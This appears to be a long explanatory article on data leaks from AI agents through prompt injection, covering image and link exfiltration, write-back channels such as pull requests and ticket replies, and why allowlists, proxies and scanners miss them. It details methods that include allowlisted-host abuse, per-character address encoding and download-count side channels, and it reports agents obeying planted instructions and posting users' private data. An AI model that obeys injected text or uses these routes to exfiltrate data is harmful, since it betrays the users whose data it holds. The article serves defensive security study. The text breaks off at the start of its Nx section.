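# How AI agents leaked data through the write actions of their own integrations

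## How an agent's integration reads and writes, and what an egress filter checks

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as searching files, sending messages or editing code. The agent reads from and writes to an outside service through a connection called an *integration*. The service might be GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, or a company's helpdesk or customer database. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger can make such an agent leak private data by placing text where the agent will read it. The data often leaves through the integration's own write actions, as a comment, a ticket reply or an edited record. A write action used this way is a *write-back channel*.

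Companies commonly guard against data theft with *egress filtering*, which restricts the outside hosts a program may contact. Write-back channels are hard to block this way because the stolen data goes to a host the agent must contact to do its job.

Many integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which an AI application calls tools on a server. Its specification defines a host (the AI application the user runs), a client (a connector inside the host) and a server (which provides the *tools*, functions the model can execute). GitHub publishes an official MCP server, and its tool list is detailed enough to follow one job from start to end.

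### Triage of one issue

Suppose the maintainer of a public software project asks an agent to go through the new issues and answer the easy ones. Issues are bug reports and requests, and strangers can usually file them on a public project. The agent calls the list_issues tool with the owner and name of the repository (the project's store of files and history). It picks an issue and calls issue_read, which returns the text the reporter wrote. It may call get_file_contents to compare the report with the code. Then it calls add_issue_comment with the owner, repository, issue number and comment text, and the reply appears on the issue's public page. If the bug is easy to fix, the agent can instead edit the code on a separate branch and call create_pull_request, which proposes the change for review.

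Each call uses the maintainer's *token*, a credential that GitHub uses to determine whose permissions apply. In the tool list that GitHub (2026) published with version 1.4.0 of the server, all five of these tools require the same permission, "repo", whether the agent is reading a stranger's bug report or posting a comment. GitHub describes the server as working across "any repository you have access to", which for a professional developer normally includes private ones. The model fills in the owner and repository as arguments to each call. Unless someone has narrowed the token's permissions, an agent can read a file in a private repository and, in the next call, paste it into a comment on a public one.

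GitHub offers ways to narrow this. It advises using separate tokens for separate projects. A read-only mode removes the write tools, and a "lockdown mode" hides issues and comments on public repositories from the agent if their author lacks push access (the right to change the code). Neither mode suits the maintainer in the example, because an agent in read-only mode cannot reply, and lockdown mode hides the outside reports that the maintainer wanted help with. GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, has a tighter limit and can access only the repository in which it is creating a pull request, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

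### Instructions from a stranger, authority from the user

Now suppose one of the issues contains instructions addressed to the agent. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called this *indirect prompt injection*, where an agent reads content with instructions hidden in it and follows them as if they came from its user. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The attack they outlined already included the model using its tools to send information back to the attacker.

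The weakness arises because the model receives the user's request and the text of the issue as one sequence of tokens. The developer Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Their behavior also varies between runs, so a given injection may fail, but an attacker can file another issue.

Computer security has long used the term *confused deputy* for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code. University of Texas lecture slides on the paper list the steps. The compiler records each job's computing time in a billing file, which it is allowed to write to but ordinary users are not. A new feature then lets users choose the file that receives their debugging output,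 and someone chooses the billing file. The operating system checks whether the compiler has permission to write there, which it does, so the compiler overwrites the bills.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the user and the system, with "no way to keep them apart". Each clause added to fix the rules for opening files made secure programs insecure or broke working ones, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen logical operators.

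The triage agent is in much the same position as the compiler, since it follows a stranger's instruction using the maintainer's token. GitHub checks whether the token permits reading the private file and commenting on the public issue, and it permits both. Nobody has stolen a password or exceeded a permission. If anything, the agent is harder to fix than the compiler, because the compiler's users at least typed the file name into a place meant for file names, while an issue is entirely free text.

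Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a rule of thumb that an agent is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data out. He worries about MCP in particular because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, but one integration can be enough. The pull request case of May 2025, which he describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, needed only GitHub's server. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether. That is hard for issue triage because the agent must read strangers' text and reply to it, so the only condition left to remove is access to private data, which requires a narrower token.

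Vendors have mostly focused on the last part of the trifecta, the route by which data gets out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found leaks of this kind since April 2023, and says the vendors usually responded by locking down that route. How well that works depends on what an egress filter can inspect.

### What each filter can inspect

The simplest egress filter is a *URL allowlist*, which lists the hosts or addresses that a program may contact or a page may load and blocks all others. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes one for agents. The firewall routes web traffic from the agent's container through a proxy, a program that relays requests, and the proxy checks each domain against the list. An entry for github.com also covers its subdomains, such as api.github.com, where programs send their requests.

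Web traffic is encrypted, and GitHub's *SSL Bump* explains that by default the proxy reads only the server name that the client announces while setting up the connection. The proxy can't see the path (the rest of the address) or the text of the request. It therefore can't distinguish a request that fetches an issue from one that posts a private file as a comment, since both go to api.github.com, which is on the list.

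An operator can have the proxy intercept and decrypt the traffic. The proxy then presents its own certificate, reads the full address of every request, and can apply rules such as "only addresses under this organisation's name". It does not log request bodies unless someone turns that on. Anyone who obtains the certificate's private key can impersonate any encrypted website for the life of the certificate, which GitHub limits to a day. GitHub lists "running untrusted code or AI agents" among the situations where interception is not appropriate, yet its *Network Permissions* offers the same setting for the agents that run in its automated workflows.

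On GitHub, the path of a request contains the repository's owner, so a path rule can restrict the agent to one *tenant*, meaning one customer's account or space on a service that many customers share. Other services identify the customer by the key inside the request, so the address doesn't identify the tenant. Even on GitHub, the path does not show the *audience*, which is everyone who can read the place the agent writes to. A company's public and private repositories have addresses of the same form, and an administrator can switch a repository between public and private without changing its address.

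All of this assumes that the write passes through the filter. According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers. So if that agent posted the triage comment through an MCP server, the filter would never handle the request. The firewall also always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub, and GitHub warns users not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution. A company's own network firewall may not handle the write either. When a developer uses GitHub's hosted MCP server, the developer's network carries a connection to api.githubcopilot.com, and the comment is written inside GitHub's systems.

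Agents often show their answers in a web page, and an answer can include an image. In an *image request leak*, the image's address contains the stolen data, which leaves when the browser fetches the image. A web page can restrict these requests with a *Content Security Policy* (CSP), a header that lists the hosts from which the browser may load images and other content. The browser blocks the leak if the attacker's host isn't on the list, but it still sends requests to listed hosts, including any data appended to the address. A CSP governs only what the browser loads for that page, so it doesn't affect a comment that an MCP server posts.

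A data-loss prevention (DLP) scanner examines the content being sent instead of the destination. *DLP gate*, the vendor grith's documentation for its scanner, lists text shaped like a credential, card numbers and large file contents among the things it looks for. Such a scanner can flag data sent to a permitted host, which an allowlist can't do, and GitHub's firewall for agents includes one as an option. An access key has a recognisable format, but much private data, such as a sales forecast or the name of an unreleased product, is ordinary prose. An agent can also encode or reword a secret so that the pattern no longer matches. The scanner needs readable text, so on an encrypted connection it has to run before the data is encrypted or depend on interception.

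Strangers can read the page where the comment is posted, and that fact would settle the triage case. GitHub stores it in the repository's settings. It does not appear in a host name, an image address or the text of the comment.

### From ordinary intrusions to four kinds of outlet

Human intruders were sending stolen data out through legitimate services, rather than their own servers, well before agents existed. MITRE, an American non-profit, describes the technique in *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), an entry in ATT&CK, its catalogue of intrusion techniques. According to MITRE, intruders use these services because machines on the network probably talk to them already, firewall rules may already permit the traffic, and the services' encryption hides the content. MITRE's examples include the group APT28, which has moved data out over Google Drive, and a campaign in which intruders took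 data through Salesforce's normal programming interface.

MITRE's countermeasures only partly apply to agents. It recommends proxies that block unauthorised services, but these don't stop leaks through authorised ones. It also suggests watching for processes that start making unusual outside connections, but calls to GitHub are normal for an agent with a GitHub integration. In the older cases the intruder needed malicious software on a machine or access to an account, whereas someone attacking an agent may need only to plant a paragraph where the agent will read it. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now has a separate entry for this. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an agent's write tools carrying stolen data in their inputs "as part of a seemingly legitimate action", such as writing an email, a document or a customer record.

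The outlets in the disclosures since 2023 fall into four kinds, though an attack can combine them.

One way to leak data is through *content posted on the service*, such as the comment in the triage example, a pull request, a ticket reply or a record. The attacker doesn't need a server, only the ability to read the post, and anyone can read a public page. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of how the company secures its automated agents, describes how an agent under an attacker's influence could encode secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments.

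*Images and links* instead carry the data in a web address, and the attacker reads it from the log of whichever server receives the request. Someone has to click a link, but an image needs no click if the page loads it automatically. The request can come long after the agent's run, when a colleague opens a message the agent wrote.

In *uploads to an attacker's account*, the agent sends data to a host on the allowlist but into the wrong customer's account. Willison notes a case involving Claude Cowork, an agent product from the AI company Anthropic. By default, Cowork allowed outbound traffic only to listed domains. Anthropic's own API was on the list, and any customer, including an attacker, can have an account there.

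*Side effects* differ from the other three in that the stolen text need not appear anywhere. They can leak data because services often publish counts of what users do. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database of software flaws, concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Affected versions could fetch any page on huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. The site counts requests for certain files as downloads. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent request files in the attacker's repositories in a pattern that encoded the data, and the attacker could recover it from the download counts. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that might be used in a similar way, star_repository, which adds a public bookmark to a project. A channel like this is slow, but it contains no secret text for a data-loss scanner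 to match. The Claude Code flaw also needed no write tool, because the agent only made read requests and the site updated its public counts in response.

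## Images and links as the first outlet, and the allowlist as the first answer, 2023 to 2024

Images were the earliest of these outlets. In spring 2023 Roman Samoilenko noticed that ChatGPT would display an image from any address the model wrote, and that a prompt could make the model put part of the user's conversation into that address. In his attack, which Willison (2023) described that April, a web page secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted both into ChatGPT. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed in *ChatGPT Plugins* that an attacker could take the chat history without the copying trick, by controlling a page that ChatGPT fetched through a plugin, an early kind of integration.

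### From an answer to a web request

Chat models usually format their answers in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. A Markdown image is a short piece of text containing a web address. The chat page converts this text into HTML, and the user's browser requests the address to get the picture. A model that can only write text can therefore make the user's browser contact a server.

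An attacker exploits this by using indirect prompt injection to make the model write an image address that starts with the attacker's server and ends with private data, such as a summary of the conversation or a password from an open document. The browser then requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Samoilenko used a one-pixel image that was almost invisible to the user.

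The user's browser sends the request, so it never passes through a firewall around the model's servers, and it normally looks the same as any other encrypted connection at an office firewall. The obvious control is therefore the chat page's Content Security Policy (CSP).

A link can contain the same data as an image, but the user normally has to click it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) also makes this distinction. The attacker therefore has to give the user a reason to click, but the page's image rules don't apply when a click opens a new page.

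### The first fixes

Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI the next day. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the demonstration for Microsoft. Bing Chat could discuss the web page a user had open, so Rehberger made a page containing a secret and instructions for the chatbot. After two turns of conversation, the chatbot wrote an image address containing the secret and a summary of the chat. An attacker could also have planted the instructions in a comment or an advertisement on someone else's page.

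Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix. His old attacks no longer worked, and he found that the page now had a CSP that allowed images only from four Bing hosts. He couldn't rule out that Microsoft had made other changes, but the policy alone would have blocked his demonstration.

Anthropic chose a different fix for its chatbot Claude that July. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude stopped loading images automatically and showed the user a button instead. An image then posed about the same risk as a link. Rehberger considered this imperfect but agreed it stopped the automatic leak. He reported in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* that OpenAI's decision was "won't fix".

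### Google Bard and the script on Google's own host

Google's chatbot Bard already had a CSP when Rehberger tested it in September 2023. Google had recently given Bard extensions that could read a user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* points out that an attacker could share a Google Doc with someone who had never asked for it, and the instructions inside would take effect if Bard pulled the document into that person's chat. Rehberger used a shared document to get Bard to write the image address, but the browser refused to load the image because his server was not on Google's allowlist.

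The allowlist included every subdomain of google.com and googleusercontent.com, which Rehberger considered "quite broad". He looked for a service on those domains that would run an outsider's code and found Google Apps Script, which lets users write small programs and publish them at an address on script.google.com. One setting allows anyone to call the program without logging in. Rehberger wrote a script that saved any data included in the requested address to his own Google Doc.

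Bard then wrote an image address that pointed to this script. The host was on the allowlist in Google's policy, so the browser sent the request. In the demonstration, the address contained the first twenty words of the user's conversation. It took him ten tries to get the instructions right, and unlike earlier chatbots, Bard needed worked examples to insert the data properly.

The CSP worked as Google had configured it. It allowed the connection because Google owned the host, but an outsider had written the program that answered there. An office firewall would not have stopped the leak either, since the traffic would have looked like an employee's browser connecting to Google. Rehberger didn't need his own server, because Google stored the stolen text.

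He reported the problem on 19 September, and when he asked about it on 19 October, Google confirmed a fix. The CSP, which listed the allowed hosts, had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that Google was now filtering data out of the addresses.

Google could have excluded script.google.com by listing exact hosts, as Microsoft did with its four. But even a short list of exact hosts is only safe if its owner knows everything that outsiders can do on each one. The email application Superhuman allowed images from the exact host docs.google.com, which also runs Google Forms, and Forms can save data that arrives in an ordinary page request. In January 2026 Willison described an attack in which Superhuman's assistant sent the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form this way. Superhuman has since fixed the vulnerability.

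Google later made its policy stricter. Google (2025) said that Gemini, Bard's successor, does not render images from external addresses at all. But undated research by the security company Checkmarx lists Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot Chat as products that leaked data through image requests, so the problem may not be solved for either company.

### ChatGPT's URL check

By November 2023, Rehberger's status list in Embrace The Red's *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions* marked six of seven products as fixed; the exception was ChatGPT. The next month, OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe, which Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains. Before showing an image, the chat page sent the image's address to an OpenAI service and loaded the image only if the service classified the address as safe. Willison (2023) found this "a bit weird", since OpenAI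 could have blocked outside images altogether.

Rehberger found several gaps on the first morning. OpenAI didn't publish the check's criteria, whereas anyone can read a CSP. Some images from arbitrary sites still loaded, including a few from his own server. He set up a separate address for each letter and digit, and nine of the 36 passed the check, for no reason he could work out. A model could therefore spell out a short secret, one request per character. He described this as slow, limited and easier to notice than sending everything at once. The check also ran only in the web version of ChatGPT. OpenAI added it to the iPhone and Mac apps in September 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*.

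A larger gap was that the check trusted some hosts that attackers could use. In October 2024 Rehberger told OpenAI that the check accepted addresses on windows.net, where Microsoft rents out cloud storage. Anyone can open a storage account there and read the log of requests made to it. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that a trusted host is useful to an attacker only if it accepts data in an ordinary page request and the attacker can see what arrived. Google's script host had met the same conditions a year earlier. Since then, the potential harm had grown because ChatGPT had begun keeping details of earlier conversations where an injected instruction could reach them.

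Tenable, another security company, reported a different weakness in December 2024. Its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), says the check always accepted bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to other websites, so an approved address could take the browser to an unapproved site. A CSP would have handled this better, because browsers also apply it to the host a redirect leads to. This problem and Rehberger's were both still open when Tenable and Rehberger published their advisories in 2025.

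According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the new rule, under which ChatGPT can load an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations, so an address that the model has just composed from someone's private data is very unlikely to be in its index. When an address isn't in the index, OpenAI either warns the user or tells the agent to try another site.

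OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites: a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one, as in Tenable's case, and strict lists produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings. Its newer rule is considerably better than the 2023 version of url_safe because a familiar host is no longer enough for a URL to pass.

Spelling out a secret through a choice of addresses proved harder to stop. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering addresses, so the researchers gave the model a set of complete addresses to choose from. Its choices encoded the data, though each address was harmless by itself. OpenAI fixed this in mid-December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). Rehberger still considers small leaks possible, because any sizeable website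 has enough pages in the index to assign a different one to each character. Browsers make this harder, since they may not request a stored page again and their requests can arrive out of order. He suggests that OpenAI stop the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

ChatGPT also still loaded some outside images. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported Permiso Security's finding that ChatGPT automatically fetched images whose addresses came from a page it had just summarised. Permiso was mainly concerned about phishing. An image address that the page's author fixed in advance wouldn't contain the user's data.

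### Slack AI and the link that needed a click

The best-known leak through a link in this period involved Slack, the workplace chat service. Its assistant, Slack AI, answered questions by searching the messages a user could read, including those in the user's private channels and all the workspace's public channels. The security company PromptArmor found that a colleague with no access to a private channel could get data out of it.

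PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* gives the example of a developer who keeps an API key (a password for a program) in a private channel. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. Later the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search returns both messages, and the model follows the attacker's instruction. It replies with an apparent error message and a link for logging in again. The link's address points to the attacker's server and contains the key. If the developer clicks, the attacker can read the key in the server's log.

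Unlike in ordinary phishing, the victim never types the secret. Slack AI has already put it in the address, and the request appears in an answer from a tool the company provides. The victim would also have struggled to find the cause, because Slack AI cited only the developer's private channel as its source and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results.

An allowlist of image hosts would not have helped, because the answer contained a link and no image. A company could have blocked the click by letting staff visit only approved websites, but few workplaces could tolerate that, and a chat service can hardly forbid links to outside sites.

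PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, saying that all members of a workspace can search public channels by design. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key had been in a private one. PromptArmor published on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and an account in the same workspace, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. PromptArmor suspected that people outside the workspace might also be able to carry out the attack, because Slack AI had begun reading uploaded files that week, but it had not tested this.

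A link could leak data even if the user never clicked it, because Slack, Discord and similar services often fetch a link as soon as it appears in a message to show a preview. Willison (2024) passed on Rehberger's warning that an agent posting into such a chat could leak data through the preview alone. The chat service makes that request itself, so the CSP of the page where the user reads the message has no effect on it. Developers can turn previews off for messages their app posts to Slack. PromptArmor later found that OpenClaw, an agent used through messaging apps, was exposed to this kind of leak by default on Telegram.

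### What vendors concluded

By the end of 2024, Rehberger had found the image leak in eleven products, which he lists in his paper *Trust No AI* (2024). Vendors by then mostly treated it as a display problem that they could fix by restricting which hosts a chat window loads images from. When GitHub fixed Copilot Chat in June 2024, Willison described the change as disabling images from untrusted domains. After Mistral restricted images in its chatbot Le Chat, he wrote that all chat interfaces should do the same.

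An allowlist is a sensible defence because the browser blocks requests to unlisted hosts even when the model follows planted instructions, which nobody can reliably prevent. Microsoft calls such a defence *deterministic*, meaning it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and contrasts it with classifiers that catch only some injections.

An allowlist blocks only the hosts that are not on it, and Rehberger had already got data out of Bard through a listed host in 2023, before most of these fixes existed. Many vendors seem to have treated the Bard case as a bug in one product rather than a warning about any host where strangers can run programs or store data. In 2025 researchers again got data past image restrictions, in Salesforce's Agentforce (the ForcedLeak attack) and GitHub's Copilot Chat (CamoLeak).

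Restricting images also does not restrict an agent's write tools. Microsoft's 2025 account lists these tools as a separate route for leaks and gives the example of an application that can write to public GitHub repositories.

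## Private data posted in pull requests and ticket replies, May to August 2025

On 26 May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published a demonstration in which an agent copied a user's salary from a private repository into a pull request that anyone could read. The agent worked through GitHub's official MCP server, and the attacker needed no server of their own because the data stayed on GitHub.

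### The issue on the Pac-Man project

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, uses a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. The public repository contained a Pac-Man game, and the private ones contained personal projects and information about the user. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, and ran it with Claude 4 Opus, which was then new.

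The researchers first acted as the attacker and filed an issue on the game's repository, which any stranger could do. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the issue praised the project and asked for more information about its author to be added to the README, the introductory file shown on a repository's front page. It also asked for a list of the author's other repositories. The researchers then acted as the user and asked Claude to look at the open issues.

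With no further input from the user, the agent went through the issues, found the planted one, and read from the private repositories. It then wrote what it had learned into a README change and submitted it as a pull request on the public project. The pull request contained the name of a private repository (Jupiter Star), the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

The attack did not require anyone to accept the pull request. As heise online notes, the text never reached the README, but everyone can see a pull request on a public repository. Review can keep bad changes out of a software project because a proposed change doesn't affect the code until a maintainer merges it, but it can't prevent a leak, since strangers can read the proposal as soon as the maintainer can.

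The user had an earlier chance to stop the attack, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default. Invariant says that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does, though it gives no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmations help only if the user checks every detail of every action, which is a burden when an agent makes many calls. The first few confirmations would have been for listing and reading issues, which the user had asked for. To catch the attack, the user would have had to question why the agent was requesting a file from a private repository, or read the whole README edit before approving it.

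### Whether GitHub could have patched it

Invariant argues that the flaw is not in the server's code and that GitHub cannot fix it with a server patch. The server received valid requests made with the user's own token and had no record of what the user had typed into Claude. Willison wrote at the time that he didn't know the best fix.

The claim is a little too strong, though, because GitHub's lockdown mode is a change to the server and would have hidden the planted issue from the agent. When the mode was still a proposal, DevClass called it "interesting but crude", since it would also hide many useful contributions.

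If maintainers need reports from outsiders, some part of the system has to detect when an agent reads private data and then writes to a public place. The MCP server handles both calls, so it could in principle block the combination. Invariant, which sells software for this, proposes putting the check in a separate layer that limits the agent to one repository per session.

Invariant chose Claude 4 Opus partly to show that a model's safety training was not enough. It reports one successful run and no success rate, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often the model would have refused. Invariant says that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack, but it doesn't name them. It published the full trace of the agent's tool calls, so the sequence is easy to check. The company tested only Claude Desktop, but claims, based on the system's design, that any agent using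 the server is exposed. That seems reasonable, although a different model might have ignored the instructions in the issue.

### An ordinary pull request beside the leaking one

The agent that leaked the data might also have made a similar pull request for good reasons. Suppose that on Monday a player reports that the Pac-Man README lacks installation instructions. The agent reads the game's code, adds a paragraph of instructions and opens a pull request. On Tuesday it reads the planted issue, adds a paragraph about the maintainer's private life and opens another pull request. Suppose also that the README starts at 3,000 characters on both days and that each new paragraph has 900.

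Each job needs three writes. The agent creates a branch, saves the edited README to it, and opens the pull request. The private text leaks when the agent saves the README, before the pull request exists.

GitHub's interface for saving a single file requires the entire new file, not just the changed lines. The file must be encoded in base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters, so on both days the agent sends the README's 3,900 characters as 5,200 characters of base64.

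| | Monday's pull request | Tuesday's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Host | api.github.com | api.github.com |
| Endpoints | Branch, file and pull request addresses of the public repository | The same |
| Methods | POST for the branch and the pull request, PUT for the file | The same |
| Token | The maintainer's | The maintainer's |
| Size of the file sent | 5,200 characters | 5,200 characters |
| Origin of the new text | The game's public code | Private repositories |
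| Who could read that text before | Anyone | The maintainer |
| Who can read it now | Anyone | Anyone |

Even a proxy that decrypts the traffic would find the first five rows identical on both days.

The new paragraphs differ in wording, but a salary and a plan to move to South America have no particular format for a data-loss scanner to match.

Tuesday's pull request is a leak because the agent took facts from a private repository that only one person could read and showed them to everyone. Monday's paragraph described code that was already public, so it revealed nothing new. If the agent had opened Tuesday's pull request in the private repository instead, no new reader would have seen the facts, even though the address of the request would have differed only in the repository's name.

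A proxy that decrypts traffic and remembers earlier requests could also see that on Tuesday the agent read from private repositories before making the edit. The proxy would need a list of which repositories are private, and it would have to determine whether those reads were related to the edit. A developer whose public game uses a private library might have the agent read both repositories on a normal working day, so a rule against mixing them would block legitimate work.

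The attacker could have used an issue comment just as well as a pull request. In the 2026 GitLost attack, the data leaked through an issue comment.

### A reply in the Supabase support thread

A leak in a helpdesk ticket can expose data to just one outsider, but that person may be the attacker.

Supabase provides databases to application developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. In the demonstration, an application keeps its customers' support messages in a Supabase database. Its developer works in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the agent connects to the database through the Supabase MCP server. The developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets.

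An attacker's ticket contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, reads a private table named integration_tokens, and adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker opens the ticket like any other customer and reads the tokens.

The agent wrote one new row to a table called support_messages. The application shows customers the messages in their own tickets, so adding the row amounted to sending a reply. The agent did not need to send an email or contact any outside website. The data left the company later, when the attacker's browser loaded the support page, which was ordinary customer traffic to the company's own application. A filter on the developer's computer would have checked a connection to Supabase that the developer needed anyway.

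The agent also needed the user to approve fewer tools than in the GitHub case. GitHub has separate tools for reading a file and opening a pull request, so a user can always allow the first and still confirm each use of the second. On Supabase, the agent used the server's single tool for running database commands for both the read and the write. A user who had told the editor always to allow that tool, perhaps to save time on lookups, would have allowed the write too.

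Supabase offers row-level security, a set of database rules about which rows each user may see. The rules were switched on, but General Analysis said that the agent connected with a role called service_role, which bypasses them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) lists it as untrue that MCP bypasses row-level security, but it also says that a server may run with higher privileges and that this one did, which is consistent with General Analysis's account. The rules wouldn't have prevented the last step either, because customers are supposed to be able to read replies to their own tickets.

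Supabase said in September 2025 that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had wrapped query results in text warning the model not to obey any instructions they contained, and had tested this on weaker models that were easier to fool. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk, but Supabase concluded that they were not enough by themselves.

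Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to a production database, meaning the one that a live application uses. This is good advice, because a development copy doesn't contain the secrets and customers don't read the replies an agent writes there. But Supabase admits that many people who build applications with AI have only a production database and no security team. The advice is also hard to follow when an agent is meant to help with current tickets, because those are in the production database.

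Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which its documentation already recommended when General Analysis published. Willison points out that this mode would have blocked the reply, because the agent could not have written to the database. He still considered the risk enormous, and Supabase calls prompt injection its number one concern even in read-only mode. An agent in that mode can still read the tokens and send them out through any other outlet in the same session, such as a second integration that can post messages.

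Supabase recommends that users who leave writes enabled confirm each tool call by hand. It warns that people will tire of doing so, and advises them to check that no part of a request is off screen when they approve it. This check is especially important when data can leak through a posted reply, because the private data is in the text the user is approving, and a long reply may not fit in the window.

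### A Jira ticket answered with internal data

A few weeks before Willison's post, Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian, which makes the work tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) used Jira Service Management, a helpdesk where outsiders submit tickets through a portal and a company's staff answer them. Atlassian had launched its MCP server that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

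In the demonstration, an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer processes it using Claude Sonnet connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The agent uses the engineer's permissions to collect internal data from the company's tenant and write it into the ticket, where the outsider reads it. The outsider never connects to the MCP server or logs in as a member of staff.

The support agent demonstration is probably the hardest of the three to tell apart from normal work. A pull request full of personal details looks odd on a Pac-Man project, and a developer's editor doesn't usually answer customers, but a support agent normally looks things up in internal systems and writes the results in tickets. The attack didn't change who could read the ticket, and the agent would have used the same tool to post a correct answer to a real question in the same place. The only difference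 was that the reply contained information the customer shouldn't have seen. Even a rule based on where information came from would need care, because a helpful reply often does include information from an internal system, such as the date of a planned repair.

Waizel and colleagues give less detail than Invariant. In their written account, they don't identify the internal records the agent took or say how reliably the attack worked. They also report finding many companies with Atlassian service portals through a web search, and they present these as potential targets. A portal is vulnerable to this attack only if someone at the company uses an agent that can both read internal data and reply to tickets, which the search doesn't show.

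Waizel and colleagues also sketch a second attack, aimed at employees, that they did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a request through the portal. A product manager answers it with an agent, which adds a comment to every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. An employee clicks the link the next day, and malware on their computer gives the attacker a way into the company. This last step is the least convincing, because they don't explain how just opening the page would install the malware. The earlier steps need nothing beyond what the first attack used. The link would also be unusually believable, because it would appear in the company's own tracker, in a comment posted under a colleague's account.

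Cato regards this as a general pattern rather than a fault specific to Atlassian. Atlassian also warns customers that letting agents act for people through MCP carries inherent risks, including prompt injection.

### When the vendor's server makes the write

The table of two pull requests is based on the assumption that the write to GitHub travels over the customer's network, which is true if the MCP server runs on the maintainer's computer. As heise online explains, GitHub provided its server as a separate open-source tool at the time of the Invariant demonstration. A copy running locally sends its requests to api.github.com over the local network.

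Atlassian runs its own MCP server. Willison (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, quotes the company's description of a "Remote MCP Server" that can create issues and pages. Supabase said in September 2025 that it had never offered a hosted MCP server but planned to, and it now gives instructions for connecting to one at mcp.supabase.com.

With these servers, as with GitHub's hosted one, the customer's network carries only the tool call, and the vendor's systems perform the write. A filter has less to inspect in a tool call than in a request to GitHub's ordinary interface, because an MCP client normally sends all its messages to a remote server as POST requests to a single address. Reading the attacker's ticket, reading the private data and writing the reply therefore use the same host, path and method, and differ only in the request body, which names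 the tool and its inputs.

A company that decrypts its employees' traffic could still use a proxy to refuse any Supabase connection that lacks the read-only setting, because Supabase puts that setting in the address the client connects to. Waizel and colleagues suggest a rule, enforced with Cato's own product, that blocks or flags calls to remote MCP tools that create, add or edit something. This rule would have caught the write into the Jira ticket, but also every legitimate reply. If it only raised alerts, someone would have to review them all and would get about as fatigued as the person clicking "Allow".

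### The Nx compromise and the victims' own accounts

The three demonstrations used researchers' own set-ups. In August 2025, real attackers stole credentials from well over a thousand people and published them on GitHub. Although they did not use an agent's integration, the attack is relevant because the data leaked through the same channel, and its scale shows how much data can leak that way.

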